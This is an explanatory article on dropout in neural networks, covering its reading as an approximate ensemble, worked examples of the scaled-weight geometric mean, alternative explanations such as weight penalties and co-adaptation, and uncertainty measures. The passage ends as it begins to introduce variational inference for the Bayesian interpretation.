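# Dropout as an approximate ensemble: what it says about uncertainty and adversarial robustness

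## What are dropout, ensembles and model uncertainty?

Dropout trains neural networks by switching off a randomly chosen part of the network at each training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, where a large network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The method worked, took only a few lines of code to implement, and spread quickly.

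Researchers then built a much more ambitious argument on dropout. They argued that it trains an ensemble (a collection of models that pool their predictions), and that this ensemble approximates Bayesian inference, which considers many settings of a network's weights and counts each according to how plausible the data make it. On this view, disagreement within the ensemble measures model uncertainty, and because inputs built to fool a network lie where that uncertainty is high, the disagreement should expose them. Each claim depends on the one before it, so a weakness in an early claim weakens all the later ones.

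### Networks and overfitting

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit takes the outputs y₁, y₂, … of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

output = f(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b)

One popular choice of f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. In a classifier, the last layer converts its sums into probabilities over the possible classes. Training begins with random weights. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that increases as the network assigns less probability to the right answers. It then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.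 It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

A large network can have far more parameters than training examples. One of the networks in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) had more than 65 million parameters and learned from only 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the standard MNIST set. A network that large can fit the training images almost perfectly with many different settings of its weights. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that these settings give different predictions on new images, and that almost all of them do worse on them than on the training set.

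Srivastava and colleagues attributed overfitting to co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with particular other units, some of which exist mainly to correct its mistakes. A network with co-adapted units can fit the training set very well but fail on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers compared co-adaptation to a conspiracy of fifty people who must all play their parts correctly, and suggested that ten conspiracies of five would do more damage.

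### One dropout step

The drop rate p is the probability that a unit is dropped. For each training example, the program draws a new mask, which is a list with one entry per unit. Each entry is independently 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The program multiplies the layer's outputs by the mask and divides the result by 1−p.

Take a layer of four units and a drop rate of 0.5:

- outputs of the layer: (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 3.0)
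- mask: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- after the mask: (2.0, 0, 1.0, 0)
- after dividing by 0.5: (4.0, 0, 2.0, 0)

Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights (0.5, 1.0, −0.5, 0.2) and no bias. Its weighted sum is 1.6 without dropout, 4.0 × 0.5 − 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 under this mask, and 1.2 under the mask (0, 1, 1, 1). The purpose of the rescaling is to make the average over all sixteen masks exactly 1.6, which it does because each input is present half the time and counts double when it is. This match generally doesn't survive the non-linear function f that comes next, because the average of f over many sums is generally different from f of the average sum.

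Each mask leaves a smaller network, called a subnetwork. The program computes the loss on that subnetwork and sends the gradient back through it alone, so a dropped unit's weights get no gradient from that example. The next example gets a new mask. Since any other unit may be missing, each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of units.

The rescaling can also happen after training. Srivastava and colleagues left the surviving outputs unscaled during training, then multiplied the weights by the probability of keeping a unit. They showed that this is equivalent to rescaling during training, given suitable adjustments to the learning rate and starting weights. Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, whereas in current software such as PyTorch's Dropout module, p is the probability of dropping one. Formulas copied unchanged from one convention to the other are therefore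 wrong, except at p = 0.5, where the two probabilities are equal.

The rescaled mask entry is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance p/(1−p), where p is the drop rate. The variance is 1 at a drop rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 at 0.1, so the drop rate sets how much noise goes into the network. The noise doesn't have to come from zeros. When Srivastava and colleagues drew the multiplier from a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the error on MNIST fell from 1.08% to 0.95%, with almost no change on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

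Dropout became popular as a remedy for overfitting. The best published result on MNIST for a plain network had been 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half the hidden units (those between input and output) and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, then to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the input pixels. In later experiments, test error stayed roughly flat for drop rates between 0.2 and 0.6. The amount of training data mattered more. Dropout gave no improvement with only 100 or 500 training images, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise from dropout.

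Standard dropout removes whole units. A variant called DropConnect removes individual weights, so each unit remains but receives input from only a random subset of the layer below. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues introduced it as a generalisation of dropout in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (2013).

### Ensembles, and when averaging helps

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them or by taking a vote. It is easy to see why this might help and just as easy to overestimate how much. For numerical predictions there is an exact answer, which Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 and which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take as their starting point:

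squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Averaging the predictions of several models removes the part of their error on which they differ and leaves the part they share. Suppose the true value is 10. Two models that predict 8 and 12 each have a squared error of 4, but their average is 10, so the ensemble's error is zero. If both models predict 12, each still has a squared error of 4, and so does the ensemble. If they predict 11 and 13, their average squared error is 5, and averaging the predictions removes the 1 due to their disagreement and leaves an error of 4.

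Adding more members does not get around this. Ganaie, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble deep learning*, give the corresponding formula for the expected error of M models, leaving aside noise in the target:

expected squared error = bias² + (1/M) × variance + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Bias is the members' average systematic error, variance is how much a single member's prediction varies between training runs, and covariance is how much the members' predictions vary together. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the variance and covariance terms add up to 1 for a single member, 0.64 for ten members and about 0.60 for a thousand. Adding more members can't bring the total below 0.6. This limit matters when dropout is described as an ensemble of astronomically many networks, because the subnetworks share the same weights, which is an obvious reason to expect their errors to be correlated.

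The classic way to get ensemble members that differ is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). Bagging draws N examples at random *with replacement* from a training set of N, so some appear several times and others (about 37% in a large set) not at all. It trains a model on this resampled set, repeats the procedure, say, fifty times, and averages the predictions or takes a vote. With decision trees, Breiman's bagging cut classification errors by between 6% and 77%, depending on the dataset.

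Bagging depends on instability, Breiman's term for when a small change in the training data produces a noticeably different model. Decision trees and neural networks are unstable. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are stable, so bagging does little for them or makes them slightly worse. Voting can also increase errors on some inputs. If 60% of the resampled models choose the same wrong class for an input, a single model is right up to 40% of the time, but a vote among many models is almost always wrong.

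Diversity among an ensemble's members is therefore not useful in itself, because making the members worse can also make them more diverse. Wood and colleagues argue that diversity should be traded off against the quality of the members, much as one trades bias against variance in a single model.

The practical obstacle to ensembling large networks is compute, since fifty members need fifty training runs. Deep ensembles need fewer runs because they average only a handful of networks, each trained from different random starting weights. Dropout was appealing because it seemed to offer an ensemble from a single run.

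### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier may give two classes equal probability because of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) uses the example of a coin. A model that has seen a million fair tosses should still predict heads with probability one half, and a million more tosses will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The data do not fully determine the model, and more data would reduce this uncertainty.

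In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually has a narrower meaning. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the field's vocabulary with that of physicists, ties it to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. Bayesian methods express this uncertainty as the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. Many different weight settings fit those data, and a broad posterior spreads probability across them. The more their predictions for a new input disagree, the higher the epistemic uncertainty.

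In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, if a model has no information about floor area, some of the variation in house prices looks like noise. If floor area is added as a feature, the model can learn to predict some of that variation.

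To put numbers on all this, the usual tool is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ (probability of class c) × log₂(probability of class c)

A fully confident prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. Two measures of uncertainty use predictions from several models sampled from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, such as one network run repeatedly with dropout left on (Monte Carlo dropout). *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of the averaged prediction and includes both kinds of uncertainty. *Mutual information* is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it measures only the disagreement between models. Smith and Gal interpret it as how much one would learn about the weights from the true label.

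Suppose one model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone is fairly confident, with an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but each model alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The table adds two more pairs, with all values in bits.

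| Model A | Model B | Predictive entropy | Average single entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The models that predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, yet their mutual information is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as a known weakness of the measure, which can understate disagreement between models that are each unsure. The problem is more serious for the pair that agrees on (0.9, 0.1). If the second class is correct, both models are wrong, but their mutual information is zero because their predictions are identical. Mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy, so any input that makes all the sampled models confident in the same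 answer will look safe.

Some studies report the variance of the sampled probabilities instead of using entropies. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which helps explain why the two measures often behave similarly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to people, but the network labels it a dog with high confidence. Smith and Gal note that the term has no precise definition. It most commonly means an input close to a real data point that the network misclassifies with a high score.

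Defining how close an adversarial input must be to the original requires a distance measure and a limit, usually written as ε. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, though every pixel may change. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is hard to interpret without the norm, ε and the attack used.

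Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, as training does, but they hold the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and moves the input the maximum allowed distance ε in that direction. An iterative attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the input back whenever it goes past the limit. Iterative attacks are generally stronger because one gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Resisting single-step attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works.

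## In what sense does dropout train and average many networks?

Dropout can be interpreted as training an ensemble of subnetworks. When a mask can drop any of n units, there are 2ⁿ possible masks, each defining a subnetwork. Every training step draws subnetworks at random and improves them slightly. After training, one run of the full network with scaled-down weights approximates the average of all 2ⁿ predictions. Hinton and colleagues offered this interpretation when they introduced dropout, and teachers still use it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents dropout as a way to mimic an ensemble average with little computation, with the caveat that shared parameters make the two different.

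The ensemble interpretation claims that dropout averages many networks and that it works *because* it trains them as an ensemble. The averaging claim has been proved for the simplest networks and has done well in tests on deeper ones. The claim about why dropout works has much weaker support.

### Nearly all subnetworks go untrained

Srivastava and colleagues wrote that each subnetwork is trained "very rarely, if at all". In a large network, almost all subnetworks are never sampled. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 8,192 units each, which gives about 10⁴⁹³² subnetworks from the hidden units alone. They trained it for a million weight updates. Even if each update used a thousand images, each with its own mask, training would sample only a billion masks.

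Untrained subnetworks can still be usable because all subnetworks share one set of weights. At a drop rate of 0.5, a weight between two hidden units is active in a quarter of all subnetworks, so updating one subnetwork also changes an enormous number of others.

Some masks leave no working network. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) treats dropout and DropConnect as percolation, the study of whether paths through a graph survive when nodes or edges are removed at random. If a mask cuts every path from input to output, the network learns nothing from that example. At a drop rate of 0.5, a layer of ten units loses all of them about once in a thousand draws, but a layer of a thousand units practically never does.

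### How this differs from bagging

Hinton and colleagues described dropout as an extreme form of bagging, with each model trained on a single example. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, listed three differences:

- All the models share parameters, so they no longer train on truly separate datasets, and much of what is known about bagging may not apply.
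- Training stops when the ensemble as a whole starts to overfit, whether or not any single model has converged.
- There are too many models to average one by one. A fast approximation takes the place of the average, and it approximates the geometric mean, whereas bagging normally uses the arithmetic mean.

Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues argued in *Maxout Networks* (2013) that dropout resembles bagging only if each update is large enough to make the sampled subnetwork fit the current example well. If the gradient hardly changes from mask to mask, dropout turns into ordinary training of one network. This fits Srivastava and colleagues' advice to use 10 to 100 times the learning rate that suits a plain network.

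By this standard, dropout trains some networks more like ensembles than others. Goodfellow and colleagues compared rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative, with their own maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The rectified units came to output zero about 60% of the time when trained with dropout, compared with less than 5% without it. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to the layers below. The gradient's variance across dropout masks was 1.4 times larger for maxout than for rectified units at the output weights, and 3.4 times larger in the first layer. The lower layers of a rectifier network therefore probably train more like a single network than like an ensemble.

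### What the scaled pass computes

For one softmax layer, the scaled pass gives exactly the normalised geometric mean over all masks. Softmax is the function that turns a classifier's final sums, called logits, into probabilities. Let the layer have inputs hᵢ, weights wᵢc and a bias b_c for each class c. In this derivation, as in the original method, the surviving inputs stay unscaled during training and the weights shrink afterwards. Under a mask m with entries 0 and 1, the logit and probability of class c are

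z_c(m) = b_c + Σᵢ mᵢ hᵢ wᵢc

P_c(m) = exp(z_c(m)) / Z(m), where Z(m) = Σₖ exp(zₖ(m))

Now take the geometric mean of P_c over all masks, and weight each mask by a(m), its probability of being drawn:

G_c = Πₘ P_c(m)^a(m) = exp(Σₘ a(m) z_c(m)) / Πₘ Z(m)^a(m)

These means generally add up to less than 1, so we divide each by their total. The denominator above is the same for every class and cancels, which leaves

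G_c / Σₖ Gₖ = exp(z̄_c) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ), where z̄_c = b_c + (1−p) Σᵢ hᵢ wᵢc

Here z̄_c is the average logit. It equals the logit that the full network computes when its weights are multiplied by the keep probability 1−p, which completes the proof. The proof uses only the fact that the logits are linear in the mask, so it also holds for a network with one hidden layer if dropout acts only on the hidden units, because the mask then multiplies outputs that don't depend on it.

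With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Take weights (2, 1), input (1, 1), no bias and a drop rate of 0.5. The four masks are equally likely:

| Mask | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.881 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.953 |

The average logit is 1.5, so the scaled pass gives 0.818. As a check, the geometric mean of the four subnetworks' probabilities is 0.744, that of their complements is 0.166, and 0.744/(0.744 + 0.166) = 0.818. An ordinary ensemble would use the arithmetic mean, which is 0.766, so the scaled pass is noticeably more confident here.

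Hinton and colleagues also pointed out that the scaled pass is guaranteed to give the correct class a higher log-probability than the subnetworks do on average, unless all the subnetworks agree. This follows from the formula for G_c, because log(G_c / Σₖ Gₖ) is the subnetworks' average log-probability minus log Σₖ Gₖ, and Σₖ Gₖ can't exceed 1. If the positive class is correct in the example, the subnetworks' average loss (the negative log-probability) is 0.295 and the scaled pass's loss is 0.201.

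### Deeper networks

The proof no longer holds when a non-linear unit receives masked inputs. Suppose a rectified linear unit has inputs (1, 1) and weights (1, −1). Its weighted sums under the four possible masks are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which average 0, so the scaled pass outputs 0. The unit's actual outputs under those masks are 0, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the next layer receives 0 instead of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the scaled pass remains exact for a stack of purely linear layers, and for any network that stays linear over the range of inputs the masks produce. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) accordingly limits the geometric-mean reading to "specific conditions".

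Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout*, worked out where the error enters in networks of sigmoid units, which apply the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) used above. The average input to a unit is the weighted sum of the average outputs below, times the keep probability, and this step is exact because the masks are independent. Applying the sigmoid to that average input gives the normalised geometric mean of the unit's outputs, also exactly. The approximation comes in treating this geometric mean as if it were the ordinary average and passing it up to the next layer. If E is a unit's average output and V its variance across masks, the error of that step is about

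ordinary average − normalised geometric mean ≈ V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V)

The error disappears when the subnetworks agree (V = 0) and, at this level of approximation, also when the average is 0.5. In other cases it can be large, although Baldi and Sadowski concluded that it is always small after deriving an upper limit of 2E(1−E)|1−2E|. That limit can be as large as 0.19, and it applies to the approximate formula, which can itself be far off. In the four-mask example V is 0.030, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.017, but the actual values are 0.766 and 0.818, a gap three times as large. If a unit's input is −10 under half the masks and 1 under the other half, its average output is 0.37, but the scaled pass gives 0.01.

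Trained networks seem to behave much better than this worst case. Baldi and Sadowski trained an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units and sampled 10,000 masks for a fixed input. The gap between the true average and the scaled pass grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. This is partly because dropout training leaves most units close to zero, which keeps the variance in the next layer low.

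### Checking every mask

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the approximation by running every test example through every subnetwork of small trained networks. Each network had two hidden layers of ten rectified linear units, and they applied dropout only to those units, so there were 2²⁰ masks, just over a million. They trained 50 networks with different settings for each of seven two-class tasks. Four tasks were to tell apart pairs of MNIST digits, two were to tell apart pairs of forest types, and one was an artificial task of telling whether a point lies inside a diamond, with 100 training points.

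The error rates of the scaled pass and the exact geometric mean did not differ significantly on any task. The geometric and arithmetic means also had similar error rates, never more than 0.75 percentage points apart, though the relative difference occasionally exceeded 20%, mostly on the diamond task.

However, an error rate only measures how often the predicted class is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision with a threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.818 and 0.766 count as the same answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the scaled pass picks the same classes as the full average, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities match, which matters for measuring uncertainty.

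Larger networks have too many masks to enumerate, so researchers sample them. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues needed about 50 sampled masks to match the error rate of the scaled pass. More samples did slightly better than the scaled pass, but the difference was within one standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues took the geometric mean of sampled subnetworks' predictions, and its error rate approached that of the scaled pass without beating it. As they added samples, the mean's predicted probabilities also moved towards those of the scaled pass. They came closer in a maxout network than in one with tanh units, whose response is curved nearly everywhere.

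### Are the untrained subnetworks any good?

Averaging many subnetworks is useful only if most of them predict reasonably well, including those never sampled during training. Dhayalkar (2025), in *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, tried to prove that they do. Dhayalkar treats each mask as a corner of a high-dimensional cube and joins two masks if they differ in one entry. The masks drop individual weights, as in DropConnect. A subnetwork counts as generalising if its test loss minus its training loss is below 0.02. According to Dhayalkar's theorems, generalising subnetworks make up a sizeable share of all 2ᵈ masks (d is the number of weights), they form connected clusters, and their number grows exponentially with the width of the network.

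The paper proves something more modest. It shows that the average output of a linear model equals its output with scaled weights, and that masking shrinks the expected squared length of the weight vector by the keep probability. Both are standard results. The derivation of the main theorem starts from the assumption that most of the subnetworks sampled in training have low scores. The results on clustering and growth build on the same assumption, so the conclusion largely restates it.

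The derivation treats the sampled masks as uniform over all 2ᵈ possibilities, but the experiments keep each weight with probability 0.8, so almost every sampled mask has about 80% of its entries equal to 1. There are only about 2^(0.72d) such masks, which is a vanishing share of 2ᵈ and fewer than the 2^(0.8d) generalising subnetworks in the growth theorem. Dropout also draws a new mask at each step, which at this keep probability differs from the last one in about 32% of its entries, whereas the theory assumes a walk along the edges of the cube, which changes one entry at a time.

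The experiments can't make up for the theory's flaws, because the score measures only the gap between test and training loss. A subnetwork that does equally badly on both gets an excellent score. In one experiment, all 101 subnetworks sampled around a base mask counted as generalising in every setup tested. In one of those setups, ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on CIFAR-10, randomly masked subnetworks had an average test loss of 3.11, which is worse than the 2.30 from assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

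### Training rewards agreement

It helps to look at what dropout training minimises. For squared error, the identity of Krogh and Vedelsby can be rearranged as follows:

average squared error of the subnetworks = squared error of their average + variance of their predictions across masks

Each step of dropout training lowers the error of a randomly drawn subnetwork, so training minimises the left-hand side, which is the sum of the ensemble's error and the disagreement within it. The same decomposition holds for classifiers trained on log-probabilities, with the normalised geometric mean as the average and −log Σₖ Gₖ as the disagreement. In the four-mask example, the subnetworks' average loss of 0.295 splits into 0.201 for the ensemble and 0.094 for disagreement. Since the subnetworks share weights, training can reduce the disagreement by adjusting those weights so that the outputs depend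 less on the mask.

Warde-Farley and colleagues ran an experiment that in effect removes the disagreement term. In *dropout boosting*, they drew masks exactly as in dropout and updated only the sampled subnetwork, but they trained it to increase the log-probability that the whole ensemble assigned to the right answer. (Boosting methods train each new model to make up for the errors of the others.) They approximated the ensemble's prediction with the scaled pass.

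In ordinary dropout, the error that training sends back from the output is the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the rest) minus the *subnetwork's* probabilities, whereas dropout boosting subtracts the *ensemble's* probabilities. (The published formula has a plus sign where this requires a minus.) In dropout boosting, a subnetwork that gets an example badly wrong therefore receives almost no correction as long as the ensemble gets it right.

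Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 50 networks with each method on MNIST, using matched settings. Dropout consistently beat plain training. Dropout boosting was no better than plain training on average, and the two did not differ significantly (p > 0.7). Dropout and dropout boosting used the same noise, so noise alone can't explain dropout's benefit. They took this as support for the view of dropout as bagging, since boosting a huge ensemble of fairly strong models might well overfit. But dropout boosting also trains a vast ensemble with shared weights and averages it in the same way. Unlike dropout, it doesn't train each subnetwork to be right by itself.

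Another of their experiments kept the ensemble and removed the sharing. They trained 360 separate networks on MNIST, each on its own resampled training set and with one random mask that stayed fixed throughout. The geometric mean of all 360 had a test error of 1.66%, against 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout. That is no better than the 1.60% record for a plain network from before dropout. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the separate networks, which used settings tuned for dropout, and 360 is tiny next to the number of subnetworks in dropout. Still, if averaging many thinned networks were the main source of the benefit, one would expect 360 of them to get closer. (Separately trained networks that keep all their units are a stronger competitor, taken up later.)

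### Co-adaptation

Srivastava and colleagues thought dropout probably works mainly because it breaks up co-adaptation. This explanation fits both experiments. In a network with a fixed mask, a unit always operates with the same other units and can come to depend on them. In dropout boosting, units can compensate for each other's errors, because training optimizes only the joint prediction.

Their direct evidence for it is weaker. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on MNIST with 256 hidden units each, one with dropout and one without. The two had similar test errors, even though many units in the dropout network detected edges, strokes or spots, while individual units in the other showed no meaningful pattern.

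Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, give the idea stronger theoretical support for two-layer networks. They derived equations that fully describe how such a network changes during training when its inputs have very many dimensions. In these equations, dropout reduces harmful correlations between hidden units and lessens the effect of wrong labels, and the best drop rate rises with the amount of noise in the data.

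### Dropout as a penalty on weights

A third explanation does without subnetworks altogether. It treats dropout as a penalty on large weights, adjusted to the data. Linear regression shows this exactly. Let the rescaled mask entries have mean 1 and variance p/(1−p), as before. For a target y, averaging the squared error over masks gives

average error = (y − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)² + p/(1−p) × Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

With weights (2, 1), input (1, 1) and a target of 3, the full model has no error. At a drop rate of 0.5, its outputs under the four masks are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the average squared error is 5. All of that error comes from the penalty. Srivastava and colleagues identified the result as a form of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. With dropout, the multiple for each weight is proportional to the sum of its squared inputs.

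The penalty in this formula is the variance of the prediction across masks, which is the disagreement term in the previous identity. Baldi and Sadowski reached the same result by showing that the dropout gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the ensemble's error plus a weight penalty. In the linear case, the average of all the subnetworks is another linear model of the same size, so averaging adds nothing that a single model couldn't do, and whatever dropout contributes must come through the penalty.

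Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, where it holds to a first approximation. For logistic regression, the penalty for one example is roughly

½ × p/(1−p) × P(1−P) × Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ²

where P is the predicted probability. The factor P(1−P) is close to zero for confident predictions, so a weight that is active mainly in confident predictions gets off lightly. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, which means that unlabelled data can help to estimate the penalty. Wager and colleagues built a method on this and improved on the best published results for classifying film reviews from the website IMDB. The ensemble reading doesn't obviously suggest such a method.

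An ordinary penalty on squared weights cannot replace dropout, at least in deep networks. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues on MNIST, the penalty gave an error of 1.62% alone and 1.25% with dropout added. A data-dependent penalty might still explain the difference, but nobody has an exact formula for it beyond simple models. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) reports that in an intermediate case, a linear network with one hidden layer, averaging over the masks leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank weight matrices.

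Multiplying each unit's output by Gaussian noise works about as well as applying random masks. The penalty view explains this easily, because in linear regression the penalty depends only on the mean and variance of the multiplier. The result also makes the count of 2ⁿ networks look incidental, since Gaussian noise never removes a unit. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, listed other interpretations, including dropout as data augmentation, and found that neither the ensemble interpretation nor the Bayesian one had completely dominated research.

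### Very large networks

Recent theory suggests that all three explanations may fail for very large networks. It builds on Wei, Kakade and Ma's 2020 distinction between two effects of dropout on the gradient. Dropout shifts the average gradient, which amounts to adding a penalty, and it scatters individual gradients around that average.

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, studied what happens to each effect as a two-layer network becomes infinitely wide. In their setup, the network's output is the mean of the contributions of its n hidden units. Masking adds a variance to this mean of

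p/(1−p) × (average squared contribution)/n

With a fixed drop rate, the variance goes to zero as n grows. Typical subnetworks then give the same prediction as the full network, so there is no disagreement to penalise and averaging gains nothing. The penalty remains only if the keep probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so that only a few units are active at any step, and the learning rate shrinks at least as fast. Chizat and colleagues call such learning rates impractically small.

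At ordinary learning rates and a fixed drop rate p, the one remaining effect is that each step leaves a random share of the units unchanged and enlarges the update to the rest by a factor of 1/(1−p). The same effect comes from running the full network without a mask, computing the ordinary gradient and then setting random parts of it to zero.

Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, extended the result to deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. They compared training with dropout and training with masked gradients, starting from the same weights and using the same masks. For a network with L layers of M units and independent masks, they proved that the largest difference between the two runs, in weights or in layer outputs, is with high probability at most a constant times

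1/L + (a slowly growing logarithmic factor)/√(LM)

If the masks drop whole layers at once, the second term shrinks only as 1/√L. The theorem assumes a fixed drop rate, a fixed training length and full-dataset gradients. It also assumes smoothness conditions that standard two-layer blocks don't satisfy. Maass and Chizat call these conditions quite restrictive, but they expect a longer proof to cover such blocks. Their experiments with deep residual networks agreed with the theorem.

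Gradient masking uses no subnetwork predictions. Its updates are correct on average, so it adds no penalty, and each unit's update depends on all the other units, so nothing obvious discourages co-adaptation. Yet it did about as well as dropout in small experiments by Chizat and colleagues, and Maass and Chizat cite a 2026 study that found it surprisingly effective at large scale. They leave open why it helps. Its success is also hard to reconcile with the failure of dropout boosting, which also computes the error from the full network's prediction and updates only a random part of the weights. The main difference is that dropout boosting still runs the example through the masked subnetwork to compute the gradient.

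## How can dropout be read as Bayesian inference?

Dropout training tends to remove disagreement between subnetworks, and none of the explanations so far gives a reason to treat that disagreement as uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) offers a reason, arguing that ordinary dropout training is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference. If this is right, anyone with a network trained this way can estimate its uncertainty without retraining, by leaving dropout on at prediction time and measuring how much the predictions vary.

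### Prior, posterior and averaging

Bayesian inference starts from a prior P(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability of the observed data D if the weights are w. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

To predict the output y for a new input x, one averages over all weight settings and counts each by its posterior probability:

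P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw

Suppose the model is y = wx, and w can only be 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. If the observed data are three times as probable under w = 1, the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. At x = 1 the two values of w give predictions of 1 and 2, so the average prediction is 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43. At x = 10 they give 10 and 20, so the average is 12.5 with a standard deviation of 4.3. The uncertainty about w is the same in both cases, but the resulting uncertainty in the prediction is ten times as large at x = 10.

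P(D) is easy to compute when there are only two possible weights. In general, it is an integral of the likelihood times the prior over every possible weight setting. This integral has an exact formula for linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, but generally not for networks with non-linear units. Brute force is also infeasible, because trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

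In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) traces attempts to get round this back to the late 1980s. In 1995 Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an existing method that draws samples from the posterior by simulating a physical system. It gives good results but needs gradients over the entire dataset, which makes it impractical for large problems. Other researchers fitted a separate Gaussian to each weight. This doubles the number of parameters, and the early versions performed badly, perhaps because they ignored correlations between weights. Gal wanted a method that would work at scale without changing existing networks.

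### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation problem. One picks a simpler family of distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ r) = average of log(q(w)/r(w)) over weights drawn from q

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, so KL(q ‖ r) and KL(r ‖ q) can be very different.

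Measuring the distance to an unknown posterior sounds circular, but Bayes' theorem offers a way out. Writing E_q for an average over weights drawn from q,

log P(D) = { E_q[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) } + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on q, so raising the part in braces lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. That part contains only the likelihood, the prior and q. Its first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when weights drawn from q explain the data well. Its second term penalises q for moving away from the prior. The part in braces is called the *evidence lower bound* because it can never exceed log P(D), the log of the "evidence".

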